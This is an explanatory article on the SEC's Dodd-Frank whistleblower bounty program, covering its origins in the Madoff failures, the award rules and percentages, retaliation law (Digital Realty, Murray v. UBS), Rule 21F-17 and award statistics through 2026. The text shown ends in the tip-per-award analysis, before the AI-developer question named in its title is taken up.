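# The Dodd-Frank whistleblower program: paying employees to report fraud, and whether bounties could work for AI developers

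## What is the SEC whistleblower program, and why did Congress create it?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US investment markets, runs a whistleblower program that pays people for information about violations of securities law. Congress created the program in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, the large financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis, and the SEC has run it since August 2011. A person whose original information leads to a successful case with sanctions over $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects, according to the SEC Office of the Whistleblower's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

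A whistleblower is a person, usually a current or former employee, who reports wrongdoing by an organisation. A bounty is any payment that a law promises for such a report, and an award is a bounty under the SEC program. A tip is a report sent to a regulator.

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public must publish regular financial statements, and the SEC enforces the laws that require those statements to be true. It also pursues market manipulation, brokers and advisers who cheat their clients, and insider trading, which means trading a security using important information that the public does not have. Its powers are civil, so it can make wrongdoers pay but cannot send them to prison. *Section 922 Dodd-Frank Act* defines "monetary sanctions" to include penalties, interest and "disgorgement", which means giving up illegal profits.

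Corporate accounting fraud is the deliberate misstatement of a company's finances, such as booking sales that never happened or hiding debts. The regular check against it is the external auditor, an outside accounting firm that the company pays to examine its financial statements each year. The auditor offers only "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the statements contain no error or fraud large enough to matter to an investor.

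Auditors miss fraud partly because they cannot check every transaction, so they test samples. If a company issues 40,000 invoices in a year and 20 are fake, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 3% chance of picking even one of the fakes. Real auditors do better because they look hardest at large and unusual items and write to banks and customers to confirm balances. But they also rely on documents and explanations from managers, and managers who are running a fraud can forge the documents and rehearse the explanations. The case for paying employees to report fraud starts from the fact that some employees, such as the clerk who typed the 20 fake invoices, already know about it.

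### Earlier laws

Paying informants was an old idea in American law by 2010. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers who cheated the Union Army, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, in what is called a qui tam suit. The person files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the department declines, the person can usually continue alone. If the suit succeeds, the person generally receives 15% to 30% of the recovery. But the Act covers only fraud against the government, so an employee who knows that a company is lying to its shareholders normally has no claim under it.

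Congress first let the SEC pay for tips in 1988, in a law passed after the October 1987 stock market crash. The SEC could pay only for tips about insider trading. It could award up to 10% of the civil penalty it recovered, or nothing, and courts could not review its decision.

The SEC's earlier bounty program paid hardly anyone. *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (2010), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, lists payments totaling $159,537 to five people over more than twenty years. One of them received $102,640 of that for information that led to three cases. The SEC made its first payment, of $3,500, in 1989 and its next in 2001. Between fiscal years 2005 and 2008, it brought 204 insider-trading cases and approved three bounties.

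The inspectors found a program that barely functioned. It had no application form. Some enforcement officials sent applications to assess said they knew nothing about the bounty. About 30 people who applied between January 2005 and January 2010 never heard the outcome. The applications were also often poor. One applicant reported little more than that a stock had doubled on heavy volume before news of a rescue loan, and the official who received the application dismissed it without asking whether the applicant knew anything else.

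The SEC Office of Inspector General attributed the low use of the 1988 bounty mainly to lack of publicity. But according to Compliance Week, Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's head of enforcement, noted in his reply that the vast majority of insider-trading cases came from routine market surveillance and few came from public tips. If he was right, the 1988 law offered money for information about a violation that regulators could often detect from trading data. Because accounting fraud leaves much of its evidence inside the company, and because the old bounty's payments were small and uncertain, its failure is weak evidence about what a bounty for accounting fraud would do.

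Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act protects employees who report fraud but does not pay them for reporting it. It forbids public companies to dismiss, demote, harass or otherwise retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud. It also requires the audit committee of a company's board to set up a channel for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. Mondaq describes the SEC's later whistleblower rules as a supplement to this requirement. Employees who lost their jobs for reporting could seek reinstatement and back pay, but at first they had only 90 days to file a complaint.

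### Madoff and Markopolos

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud led Congress to consider a wider bounty, even though there had been plenty of tips about the fraud. Madoff was a prominent New York broker who also managed money for clients, and he reported remarkably steady gains to them year after year. The gains were fictitious, and Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He confessed in December 2008 to a fraud that senators put at $50 billion.

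H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, spent the following months finding out why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) gave the Senate a summary of his report, which ran to more than 450 pages. The SEC had received six substantive complaints since June 1992 and carried out two investigations and three examinations in response, but it never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff was actually trading.

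Harry Markopolos, who worked at a Boston investment firm until 2004, made the most detailed complaint. He sent versions to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags. For instance, Madoff's returns were too consistent to be possible, and he claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options (contracts to buy or sell at a price fixed in advance). Markopolos called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

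The SEC's Boston office believed Markopolos and passed the case to New York, where Madoff was based. The head of the Boston office emailed the head of the New York office to stress that the case mattered, and a couple of weeks later Boston checked that someone had taken it on. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee, in a hearing published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), that New York investigators had discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider, and had concluded from his mention of a bounty that he was after money.

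That was a bad inference, as Kotz pointed out. Markopolos had described two possible frauds, and only the one he thought unlikely, front running (Madoff trading ahead of his customers' orders), could have earned a bounty under the 1988 law. Someone writing for the money would have pushed that theory. According to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, the Inspector General also found that a branch chief had taken an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and declined to pick up the thick file he offered.

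The check that would have exposed Madoff was simple. The Depository Trust Company keeps central records of who holds which shares. A statement for one fund that had invested with Madoff showed $2.5 billion of large-company shares at the end of January 2005; the depository's records, Time reported, had Madoff holding less than $18 million. SEC staff came close to this kind of evidence several times:

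- In 1992 they wanted the depository's records, but got them from Madoff instead of from the depository.
- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005 they drafted a letter asking a securities industry body for independent trade data. They never sent it, on the ground that reviewing the data would take too long.
- In the other, a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades reported no activity in his account for the period. Nobody followed this up.
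- The enforcement staff who took on Markopolos's 2005 complaint asked the same industry body about Madoff's options on a given date, learned that he had none, and stopped there.

The two examination teams did not know about each other until Madoff told one of them. Kotz found no evidence that financial or personal connections to the Madoff family had influenced the work. He blamed inexperienced staff, examinations that were too narrow, and a readiness to accept Madoff's answers. He also found that Madoff cited the SEC's visits to win over hesitant investors, so a mishandled tip could leave the public worse off than no tip.

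Madoff is therefore an awkward argument for a bounty, because the SEC already had the information, free of charge, and could not use it. Markopolos was an outsider who had worked out the fraud himself. Kotz's testimony does not identify any of the six sources as a Madoff employee, although one was anonymous and another gave no name beyond "concerned citizen". The case directly supports better handling of tips. It supports paying insiders only if an employee with the real books would have been much harder for the New York office to dismiss.

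In *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, Markopolos (2009) urged Congress to set up a whistleblower office at the SEC that would log every tip and give it a case number. He also wanted a bounty modeled on the False Claims Act and the tax authority's program, which paid 15% to 30%. He argued that payment should be mandatory and cover every kind of securities violation. He predicted hundreds of cases a year, several dozen of them of high quality. He said that perhaps hundreds of finance professionals had suspected Madoff, and that he might have been the only one to go to the SEC and give his name. Kotz's list suggests otherwise, since it includes a May 2003 complaint from a respected hedge fund manager. Markopolos knew the subject well but was not neutral, because by then he investigated fraud for a living alongside lawyers who brought False Claims Act cases.

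### Section 922

The SEC also wanted the power to pay bounties. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, told a House subcommittee in March 2009 that, except in insider trading cases, "the main reward for being a whistleblower is the good feeling you get". The agency drafted a bill to allow bounties in any of its cases with sanctions above $1 million, and Representative Paul Kanjorski introduced it in the House that October as part of a wider investor-protection bill. The final law kept the $1 million threshold.

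The Senate's version of the reform reached the floor in April 2010 with a Senate Banking Committee report, *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010). A law firm's summary, The Employment Law Group's *Whistleblower Protections in the Finance Reform Bill*, gives the committee's reasons for the new bounty: the Madoff case, the existing program's poor record, and figures showing that tips had uncovered 54.1% of the known frauds at public companies, against 4.1% for "external auditors, including the SEC". Markopolos had given the committee the same two figures seven months earlier, citing a 2008 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Counting the SEC's examiners as external auditors was his own interpretation, and the Senate seems to have adopted it along with the figures. The bounty's stated aim was to "motivate those with inside knowledge to come forward",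 which does not describe Markopolos, who had worked from outside the firm.

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010. Its section 922 added section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the basic statute on trading in securities. Payment was optional under the 1988 bounty, but the SEC now "shall pay" a whistleblower who qualifies. The new program also covers violations of any of the securities laws, and a person whom the SEC turns down can appeal to a federal court, though generally not over the size of an award. Congress also gave whistleblowers a new right to sue employers who retaliate, and extended the period for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaint from 90 days to 180.

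Under section 21F, a whistleblower gives information to the SEC, and the SEC alone decides whether to bring a case. If its staff wrongly dismiss a good tip, as the New York office did with Markopolos's, the whistleblower gets no award and cannot sue the fraudster on the government's behalf, as a qui tam suit would allow. Congress evidently saw this gap, because section 922 also required the SEC's Inspector General to study whether people who had already gone to the SEC should be able to sue "on behalf of the Government and themselves". The study was also to examine whether the awards were large enough to bring people forward, and whether they were so large that they would attract illegitimate claims.

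The SEC still had to write the detailed rules. Its commissioners approved Rules 21F-1 to 21F-17 by three votes to two on May 25, 2011 (law firm Dorsey & Whitney, *SEC Adopts Final Whistleblower Rules*, 2011). The rules let employees go straight to the SEC without first raising the matter inside the company. They took effect on August 12, 2011, the day the program opened. In a press release that day, the SEC (2011) argued that this gives companies that want to hear about problems first a reason to build compliance systems their employees trust.

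## How does a tip become an award, and what protects the person who reports?

A whistleblower who wants an award has to send the SEC a tip and then, usually years later, apply for a share of the money. Each step has its own form and deadline, and a person whose information was decisive in the case can still lose the award by missing one. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, counted 65 awards in the fiscal year ending in September 2026.

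### From tip to payment

The whistleblower sends the tip through an online portal, or by mail or fax on Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral"). The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.21F–9 Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) requires anyone who wants an award to declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. A person who starts by emailing an SEC investigator has 30 days to follow up through the portal or on the form. After that, the SEC normally cannot pay for the information, even if the person resubmits it correctly. The SEC makes an exception only for someone who files within 30 days of learning about the requirement or hiring a lawyer, whichever comes first, and who would otherwise clearly qualify.

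A whistleblower can stay anonymous even to the SEC, but only by using a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity, reviews a form the client has signed, and submits the information on the client's behalf. If the SEC suspects deliberate lies, it can demand the signed form, and the lawyer must hand it over within seven days. The client must give the SEC their name when claiming an award.

SEC staff then sort the tips, about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, and decide which ones investigators should see. Investigators who take up a tip may ask the whistleblower to explain it and hand over any other related information. The SEC's rules don't give the whistleblower a right to updates on the investigation.

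If the SEC wins or settles the case, the claim for an award goes through these steps:

1. The SEC posts a Notice of Covered Action on its website once the final judgments or orders in a case total more than $1 million. The rules do not oblige it to contact the whistleblower, who therefore has to watch the site or pay a lawyer to do so.
2. The whistleblower has 90 calendar days from the date of the notice to claim, on a second form called WB-APP. The SEC rejects late claims.
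3. After the defendants' appeals are over, a group of enforcement staff assesses the claims. The Office of the Whistleblower sends each claimant a preliminary determination, which proposes either a denial or an award of a stated size. For claims with a plain defect, such as a missed deadline, the office can use a shorter procedure.
4. The claimant can ask within 30 days to see the material behind the decision, and has 60 days to object. A claimant who does not object to a proposed denial loses the right to go to court.
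5. The staff consider any objection and send their proposal to the commissioners. If no commissioner asks for a review within 30 days, the proposal becomes the SEC's final order.
6. The claimant has 30 days to take the order to a federal appeals court. The court can review who gets an award, but not the percentage or the split between claimants, as long as the total is between 10% and 30%.
7. The SEC pays once it has collected the money and every claimant in the same case has run out of appeals. One rejected claimant's appeal can therefore delay payment to a successful one.

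The money for awards comes from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress set up in the Dodd-Frank Act and the SEC fills with sanctions from wrongdoers. Taxpayers do not finance the awards, and the SEC does not normally take them from money it returns to defrauded investors. Under section 21F, the SEC stops adding sanctions to the fund when the balance is above $300 million.

The fund held $318.5 million at the end of September 2025, down from $361.8 million a year earlier, according to the SEC Office of the Whistleblower. The SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million from the fund that year but granted only about $60 million in new awards. The rest went toward awards granted in earlier years. If the fund runs short, the SEC will first pay the people whose cases brought in money earliest.

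### Four legal tests

The SEC pays only for original information that a person gave voluntarily and that led to a successful action with more than $1 million in sanctions. *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines these terms. The clerk who typed the 20 fake invoices is a useful example for applying them.

A tip is voluntary if the whistleblower sends it before the authorities ask. If an SEC investigator phones the clerk with questions about the invoices before she files, her tip is not voluntary, even if she was free to refuse the call. An earlier request from Congress, another federal agency, a state attorney general's office or the bodies that oversee auditors and brokers can also disqualify her. But the request has to go to the clerk or her lawyer, so a subpoena to her employer does not by itself disqualify her. She also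 stays eligible if she had volunteered the same facts to an agency such as the FBI before the SEC called. A tip is not voluntary if the person already has a legal duty to give the SEC the information.

Original information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from someone else. The clerk's account of typing the invoices qualifies, but a newspaper article about them forwarded by a shareholder does not.

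Analysis of public documents can qualify if it reveals something the public does not generally know, which is roughly what Markopolos did with Madoff's returns. He reported too early to claim an award, because the SEC must have first received the information after July 21, 2010. If a second clerk reports a month after the first, the SEC will credit her only with what she materially adds, such as emails in which a manager ordered the fakes.

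Information can lead to a successful action in two main ways. It can be specific, credible and timely enough that staff open an investigation or pursue a new line in an existing one, and the SEC then wins a case based at least partly on the conduct in the tip. Or, if the authorities are already investigating that conduct, it can contribute significantly to the result. The clerk meets this test if her list of invoice numbers prompts an investigation and the SEC wins on the fake sales, but not if investigators start from a bank's report and prove the same fraud from bank records without using her tip.

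Failing this test is hard on someone who told the truth at some risk to her job. The SEC Office of the Whistleblower considers it common sense to deny a claim when the staff on the case never received the information or did not use it. But a claimant can then lose an award because the SEC misfiled a good tip. The New York office's treatment of Markopolos suggests that this can happen.

The $1 million test applies to the money that the SEC or a court orders a wrongdoer to pay, not to the amount that investors lost. The SEC can add together cases that arise from the same facts. If the company has to pay $700,000 and its finance chief $400,000 in a separate case over the same invoices, the total is $1.1 million and the clerk's tip meets the test. If the SEC settles with the company for $900,000 and charges nobody else, her tip doesn't meet it, however good her information was.

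Once a case passes the threshold, the whistleblower can also claim a share of what certain other authorities collect in a "related action" based on the same information, such as a Justice Department prosecution of the same managers. If a comparable bounty program also covers the related action, the SEC will consider paying only if the most it could award for that action is $5 million or less, or if its own program has the closer connection to the action. The whistleblower cannot collect from both programs for the same action.

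### Auditors, compliance staff, directors and lawyers

Some people learn about fraud because their job is to find or handle it. If a compliance officer could earn millions by taking a finding straight to the SEC, they would have less reason to get the company to fix the problem. The rules therefore limit when people in several such jobs can receive awards.

| Person | Information the SEC normally will not pay for | When it can pay |
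|---|---|---|
| Director, officer, trustee or partner | Allegations that someone else brought to them, or matters they learned of through the company's process for handling possible violations | After 120 days, or in an urgent case |
| Compliance or internal audit employee, or a member of an outside firm doing that work | What they learned because of that role | After 120 days, or in an urgent case |
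| Member of a firm hired to investigate possible violations | What they learned because of that role | After 120 days, or in an urgent case |
| Accountant doing work, other than a financial audit, that securities law requires an independent accountant to do | Violations by the client or its staff | After 120 days, or in an urgent case |
| External auditor | What they learned in an audit of financial statements, if a tip would conflict with the auditor's own reporting duties | The 120-day and urgent exceptions do not apply |
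| Lawyer | Privileged communications, and what they learned while representing a client | Only if legal-ethics rules allow the disclosure |

The 120 days start when the person tells the company's audit committee, its chief legal or compliance officer, or their own supervisor. If those people evidently knew already, the 120 days are counted from when the person received the information. A case is urgent if the person reasonably believes either that a report is needed to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors, or that the company will impede an investigation.

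Suppose an internal auditor discovers the 20 fake invoices and tells the chief compliance officer on March 1. If nothing happens, the auditor can report to the SEC and seek an award starting on June 29. If the compliance officer starts shredding the invoices, the auditor doesn't have to wait.

The restrictions do not always prevent an award. The law firm Outten & Golden describes a 2026 case in which the SEC applied an exception to one of its exclusions and granted the maximum award of 30%.

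External auditors have much less chance of an award, because Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets its own reporting procedure for them. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must tell the client's management and make sure that the audit committee knows. If the company fails to act on something serious, the matter goes to the board and then to the SEC. Auditors cannot easily get an award through a friend either, because the SEC refuses to pay for information that a claimant got from an auditor in this position, unless the tip is about that auditor.

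eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms* adds people who cannot receive an award at all. They include staff of the SEC, the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies, foreign officials, and close relatives of SEC employees. A person whom a court convicts of a crime connected with the case gets nothing, and normally neither does one who knowingly lies to the SEC about it. The SEC can also permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims. It barred five people in fiscal 2025.

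### Reporting inside the company first

An ordinary employee such as the clerk does not have to wait 120 days before going to the SEC. If she tells her employer first and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats it as if she had submitted it on the day she told her employer.

Say the clerk calls the company hotline on March 1, and a colleague reports the same information to the SEC on April 1. If the clerk files her own tip with the SEC by June 29, the SEC will treat her information as if it had arrived on March 1, before the colleague's. She has to be able to prove the date of her call, so her award could depend on a record such as a dated email or a hotline reference number.

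Internal reporting can also increase what she gets credit for. If the company investigates her complaint and gives the results to the SEC, the SEC can credit her with those results, again only if she files within the 120 days. A clerk who knew about 20 fake invoices could then earn an award for a case involving 2,000.

This gives an employee a reason to report internally first if she trusts the company to investigate, but it doesn't make a dishonest manager safer to approach. Whether bounties lead employees to bypass compliance departments is a separate dispute.

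### How the SEC sets the percentage

The 10% to 30% range applies to the total award, however many people share it. Within that range the SEC uses only the factors in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award*. Four of them can raise an award:

- the significance of the information to the case, including how much staff time it saved;
- the help that the whistleblower gave, for instance by explaining complicated transactions or encouraging other witnesses to talk, with some allowance for hardship that they suffered as a result;
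- the SEC's law enforcement interest, which is greater if, say, the fraud was still going on or the practice was common across an industry;
- participation in the company's internal reporting system.

Three can lower it:

- culpability, meaning the whistleblower's own part in the violation or profit from it;
- unreasonable delay in reporting;
- interference with the company's internal system, such as giving its investigators false documents.

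The rules do not give the factors numerical weights, although the SEC Office of the Whistleblower calls significance "a critical driver" of the percentage. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay, four for culpability, and none for interference.

An employee may need months to be sure she has seen fraud, and the SEC can accept a legitimate reason for waiting when it sets her award. But it can count the delay against her if she knew the facts and came forward only after hearing that an investigation had begun. An employee who reports after her employer receives a subpoena may therefore pass the test for a voluntary tip but still get a smaller percentage.

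People who took part in a fraud can receive awards, which makes sense because they often have the best evidence. But reporting does not give them amnesty, and the SEC can still bring a case against them. It also excludes from the award calculation any sanctions that the whistleblower has to pay, or that a company has to pay mainly because of conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. If sanctions total $1.3 million and the whistleblower owes $400,000 of it, only $900,000 counts, which is below the $1 million threshold, so there is no award.

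Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the full 30% if that award would be $5 million or less. This covers cases where the SEC has collected, or reasonably expects to collect, up to about $16.7 million in total. The whistleblower must have no record of culpability or interference and must not have delayed unreasonably, though the SEC can overlook delay in limited circumstances. The SEC can also depart from the presumption if the whistleblower gave only limited help, or if a maximum award would be against the public interest or the aims of the program.

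Because of the cutoff, a larger case can lead to a smaller award. A whistleblower whose case brings in $16 million can expect $4.8 million under the presumption. If the case brings in $20 million, the presumption no longer applies, and the SEC could choose 20%, which is $4 million. But in an ordinary small case, the presumption makes most of the range irrelevant, so an employee with a clean record can estimate the award more easily.

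The SEC amended the rules again in 2022. It may now consider the dollar size of an award only as a reason to increase it, so it cannot choose a lower percentage on the grounds that 30% of a very large recovery is too much.

The SEC had not amended the award criteria or the eligibility rule again by August 2026. The items from its 2026 rulemaking agenda in Business Law Today's *Current Month (July 2026)* (2026) concern topics such as public offerings, semiannual reporting and private markets. In *CFTC proposes to amend Whistleblower Rule, signals more enforcement activity*, Jaeger (2026) reports a proposal to change the separate bounty program of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives such as futures.

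### Two invented cases

In the first case, the clerk reports the fake invoices promptly and helps investigators match them to bank records. She didn't know they were fake when she typed them. The SEC orders the company to pay $4 million, which it pays in full: $2.5 million in illegal profits, $300,000 in interest and a $1.2 million penalty. The maximum award is 30% of that, or $1.2 million, which is under $5 million. Nothing counts against her, so the presumption applies and she receives the full $1.2 million. If she had known about the fraud and waited three years to report it without a good reason, the SEC could have dropped the presumption and awarded her, for example, 15%, or $600,000.

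The second case is a larger fraud with two whistleblowers. The SEC opens an investigation after a tip from a sales manager. A year later an accountant, who knows nothing of the first tip, supplies the internal ledgers that show where the money went. The SEC obtains orders for $120 million but at first collects only $70 million, because the company is close to bankruptcy. Since 30% of $70 million is $21 million, the presumption does not apply. The SEC sets the total award at 24%, with 16% for the sales manager and 8% for the accountant. Two years later the SEC recovers another $10 million from an executive.

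| Money collected | Sales manager (16%) | Accountant (8%) | Total (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $70 million | $11.2 million | $5.6 million | $16.8 million |
| Later $10 million | $1.6 million | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| All $80 million | $12.8 million | $6.4 million | $19.2 million |

If the SEC had collected all $120 million, the two would have shared $28.8 million. The $40 million it never recovered cost them $9.6 million. Neither could do anything about the shortfall or appeal the 16–8 split.

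A whistleblower can win an award but receive no money. The SEC Office of the Whistleblower's fiscal 2025 report describes an order of September 30, 2025, that recognized a whistleblower for substantially advancing an existing investigation. This person helped staff understand complicated dealings among numerous entities, pointed them to key witnesses and documents, and assisted with subpoenas. The SEC paid nothing because it had collected nothing from the wrongdoers by the date of the order. If it collects money later, the whistleblower will be due a share.

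This risk is probably greatest in the frauds that do the most damage. A collapsed Ponzi scheme may have little money left, so a whistleblower who reports one late may help the SEC win a judgment that nobody can pay. An employee deciding whether to report has to weigh an uncertain payment, several years away, against the immediate danger to her job.

### Confidentiality and retaliation

The first protection is secrecy. The SEC does not publish whistleblowers' names, and the rules forbid it to disclose information that could reasonably identify anyone who filed properly. But it may have to reveal a whistleblower's identity to a defendant in a public case, and it can share the information with prosecutors and other regulators, including foreign ones. Secrecy may also be of little use if only three people saw the 20 invoices described in a tip, because the employer can guess who reported them.

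If the employer retaliates, the whistleblower may have a claim under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or both. The two laws protect different people.

| | Dodd-Frank Act | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | A person who reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation | Mainly employees of public companies and their contractors, including those who report only to a supervisor |
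| Where to complain | Directly to a federal court | The Labor Department first; the employee can move to a federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days |
| Time limit | Six years from the retaliation, or three years from learning the key facts, up to a maximum of ten years | 180 days |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs | Reinstatement, lost pay with interest, and other losses including legal costs |

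In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court established the requirement to have gone to the SEC first. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, which owns data centers, said the company fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC. Several lower courts had allowed people in his position to sue under Dodd-Frank, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Somers could not use Sarbanes-Oxley either, because he had missed its 180-day limit.

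The ruling makes it risky to report only inside the company. Suppose the clerk tells her manager about the invoices on March 1, the company fires her on May 1, and she writes to the SEC on May 15. When the SEC considers her for an award, it will treat her information as if she had submitted it on March 1. But she has no Dodd-Frank claim over the firing, because she was not yet a whistleblower under that Act when it happened. If the company is public, she can still use Sarbanes-Oxley, as long as she complains to the Labor Department by October 28. If she had also sent the SEC a short written report on March 1, she could have used both laws.

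The SEC put the decision into its rules in 2020. To be protected under Rule 21F-2, an employee must reasonably believe that her information relates to a possible securities violation, and must have given it to the SEC in writing before the retaliation. She does not have to qualify for an award. An earlier complaint to her manager can also be protected if she contacted the SEC before the employer retaliated. The SEC itself can bring a case against an employer that retaliates.

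Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributes part of that year's record number of tips to the ruling. This is plausible because the ruling gave lawyers a strong reason to send clients to the SEC early. But the SEC also announced two of its largest awards up to then that year, and the publicity could also have increased the number of tips.

Sarbanes-Oxley claims became easier to win in February 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that whistleblowers don't have to prove "retaliatory intent". Trevor Murray researched commercial mortgage bonds for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports gave his independent views. He said that leaders of the trading desk had pressed him to slant them, and that UBS fired him soon after he told his supervisor. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict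 because the judge had not told jurors that Murray needed to prove such intent.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not need to prove it. An employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This helps employees considerably, because evidence of a manager's motives is usually known only to the manager or held in the company's files.

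In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. UBS had dismissed him 13 years earlier. Even under a favorable rule, an employee can still face a long and expensive fight, and back pay may not make up for a lost career.

### Rule 21F-17

Companies can also discourage reports through contracts, for instance by making a departing employee promise to keep everything confidential in return for severance pay. Under Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*), nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule exempts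 agreements that cover certain information from lawyers' work for their clients. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff can also talk to her without asking the company's lawyers.

Impeding a report is itself a violation, so the SEC does not have to show that the company committed fraud, punished anyone, or actually kept an employee quiet. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form it gave to witnesses in internal investigations. The form warned them that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC said it knew of no case in which KBR had used the form to stop someone from reporting.

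The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists 11 actions under the rule that year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty against J.P. Morgan Securities. When the firm paid clients to settle complaints, it asked them to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not approach the SEC themselves. The National Law Review reported a similar settlement with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers over agreements with clients.

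Some lawyers think the SEC has gone too far. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the rule "outrageously broad" because it applies to anyone who takes any action that impedes a whistleblower. He was writing about seven more settlements, and companies that settle don't ask a judge to decide whether the SEC has exceeded its authority. The rule's breadth does have a practical benefit, because a rule that covered only employers and their employees would not have protected the J.P. Morgan clients, who knew things about their own accounts that the SEC might have wanted to hear.

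Enforcement then slowed sharply. By mid-October 2025, the SEC had gone several months without bringing a new case under Rule 21F-17. It had also pulled back from other kinds of cases, such as those over firms' failure to keep staff messages. The SEC Office of the Whistleblower's report for fiscal 2025 mentions no action under the rule and no retaliation cases.

The rule was still in force in June 2026, and it covers AI companies' exit agreements when a departing employee knows of a possible securities violation. But it deters companies only if the SEC is willing to bring cases. An employee who has signed an unlawful agreement may not know that she can ignore it, and a company that no longer expects a penalty has less reason to tell her.

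## What has the program paid and produced since 2011?

By the end of September 2026, the SEC had awarded whistleblowers about $2.4 billion, nearly half of it in two fiscal years, 2021 and 2023. (The SEC's fiscal year runs from October to September.)

Most of the figures in the table below come from the SEC's reports to Congress. The SEC's *2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021) gives the number of tips for each year from 2012, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) gives exact counts for 2022 to 2024. *SEC Whistleblower Program Shattered Several Records in FY2021* (Schweller, 2021) gives the awards for 2020. The award figures for 2016–2019 were calculated by subtracting the other years from the SEC's running totals. The tip counts stop at fiscal 2025.

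| Fiscal year | Tips | People awarded | Amount awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 3,001; 3,238; 3,620; 3,923 | 22 | $54 million |
| 2016–2019 | 4,218; 4,484; 5,282; 5,212 | 45 | $333 million |
| 2020 | 6,911 | 39 | $175 million |
| 2021 | 12,210 | 108 | $564 million |
| 2022 | 12,322 | 103 | $229 million |
| 2023 | 18,354 | 68 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | $60 million |
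| 2026 | – | 65 | $158 million |

The SEC counts a person twice if they receive awards in two separate orders, so the number of different people is somewhat lower. The counts up to 2024 add up to 432, but the SEC put the total at 444, perhaps because it changed how it counted people who apply jointly.

In September 2026 the commodities regulator, the CFTC, granted 15 awards totaling just over $158 million, according to Fuson (2026), in *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*. These awards are separate from the similar total of $158 million that the SEC awarded over the whole of fiscal year 2026.

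### How many tips lead to an award?

The number of tips grew ninefold between 2012 and 2025, but two people account for much of the recent growth. They sent nearly 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023, over 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without them, the SEC received roughly 11,400 tips in 2023, 11,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* concluded from the 2023 and 2024 figures that the program had been leveling off. The 2025 figure suggests that it has started growing again.

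The simplest way to estimate the odds of an award is to divide tips by awards, but the answer depends heavily on which tips and awards go into the sum:

| Method | Tips | Awards | Tips per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 only | 27,000 | 48 | 560 |
| All years through fiscal 2025 | 135,000 | 492 | 270 |
| All years, without the two heaviest filers | 102,000 | 492 | 210 |
| Tips from 2016–2020, awards from 2021–2025 | 26,100 | 374 | 70 |

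The first row is the most misleading, because hardly any of the people who received awards in 2025 can have sent their tips that year. The last row uses a five-year gap between tip and award, which is a guess, since the SEC says only that the process can take "several years". With the same gap, the tips of 2021 should have led to the awards of 2026, at about 190 tips per award. So the surge in tips that began in 2021 has not yet produced a matching surge in awards. The extra tips may have been weaker on average, or the SEC may have become slower or stricter.

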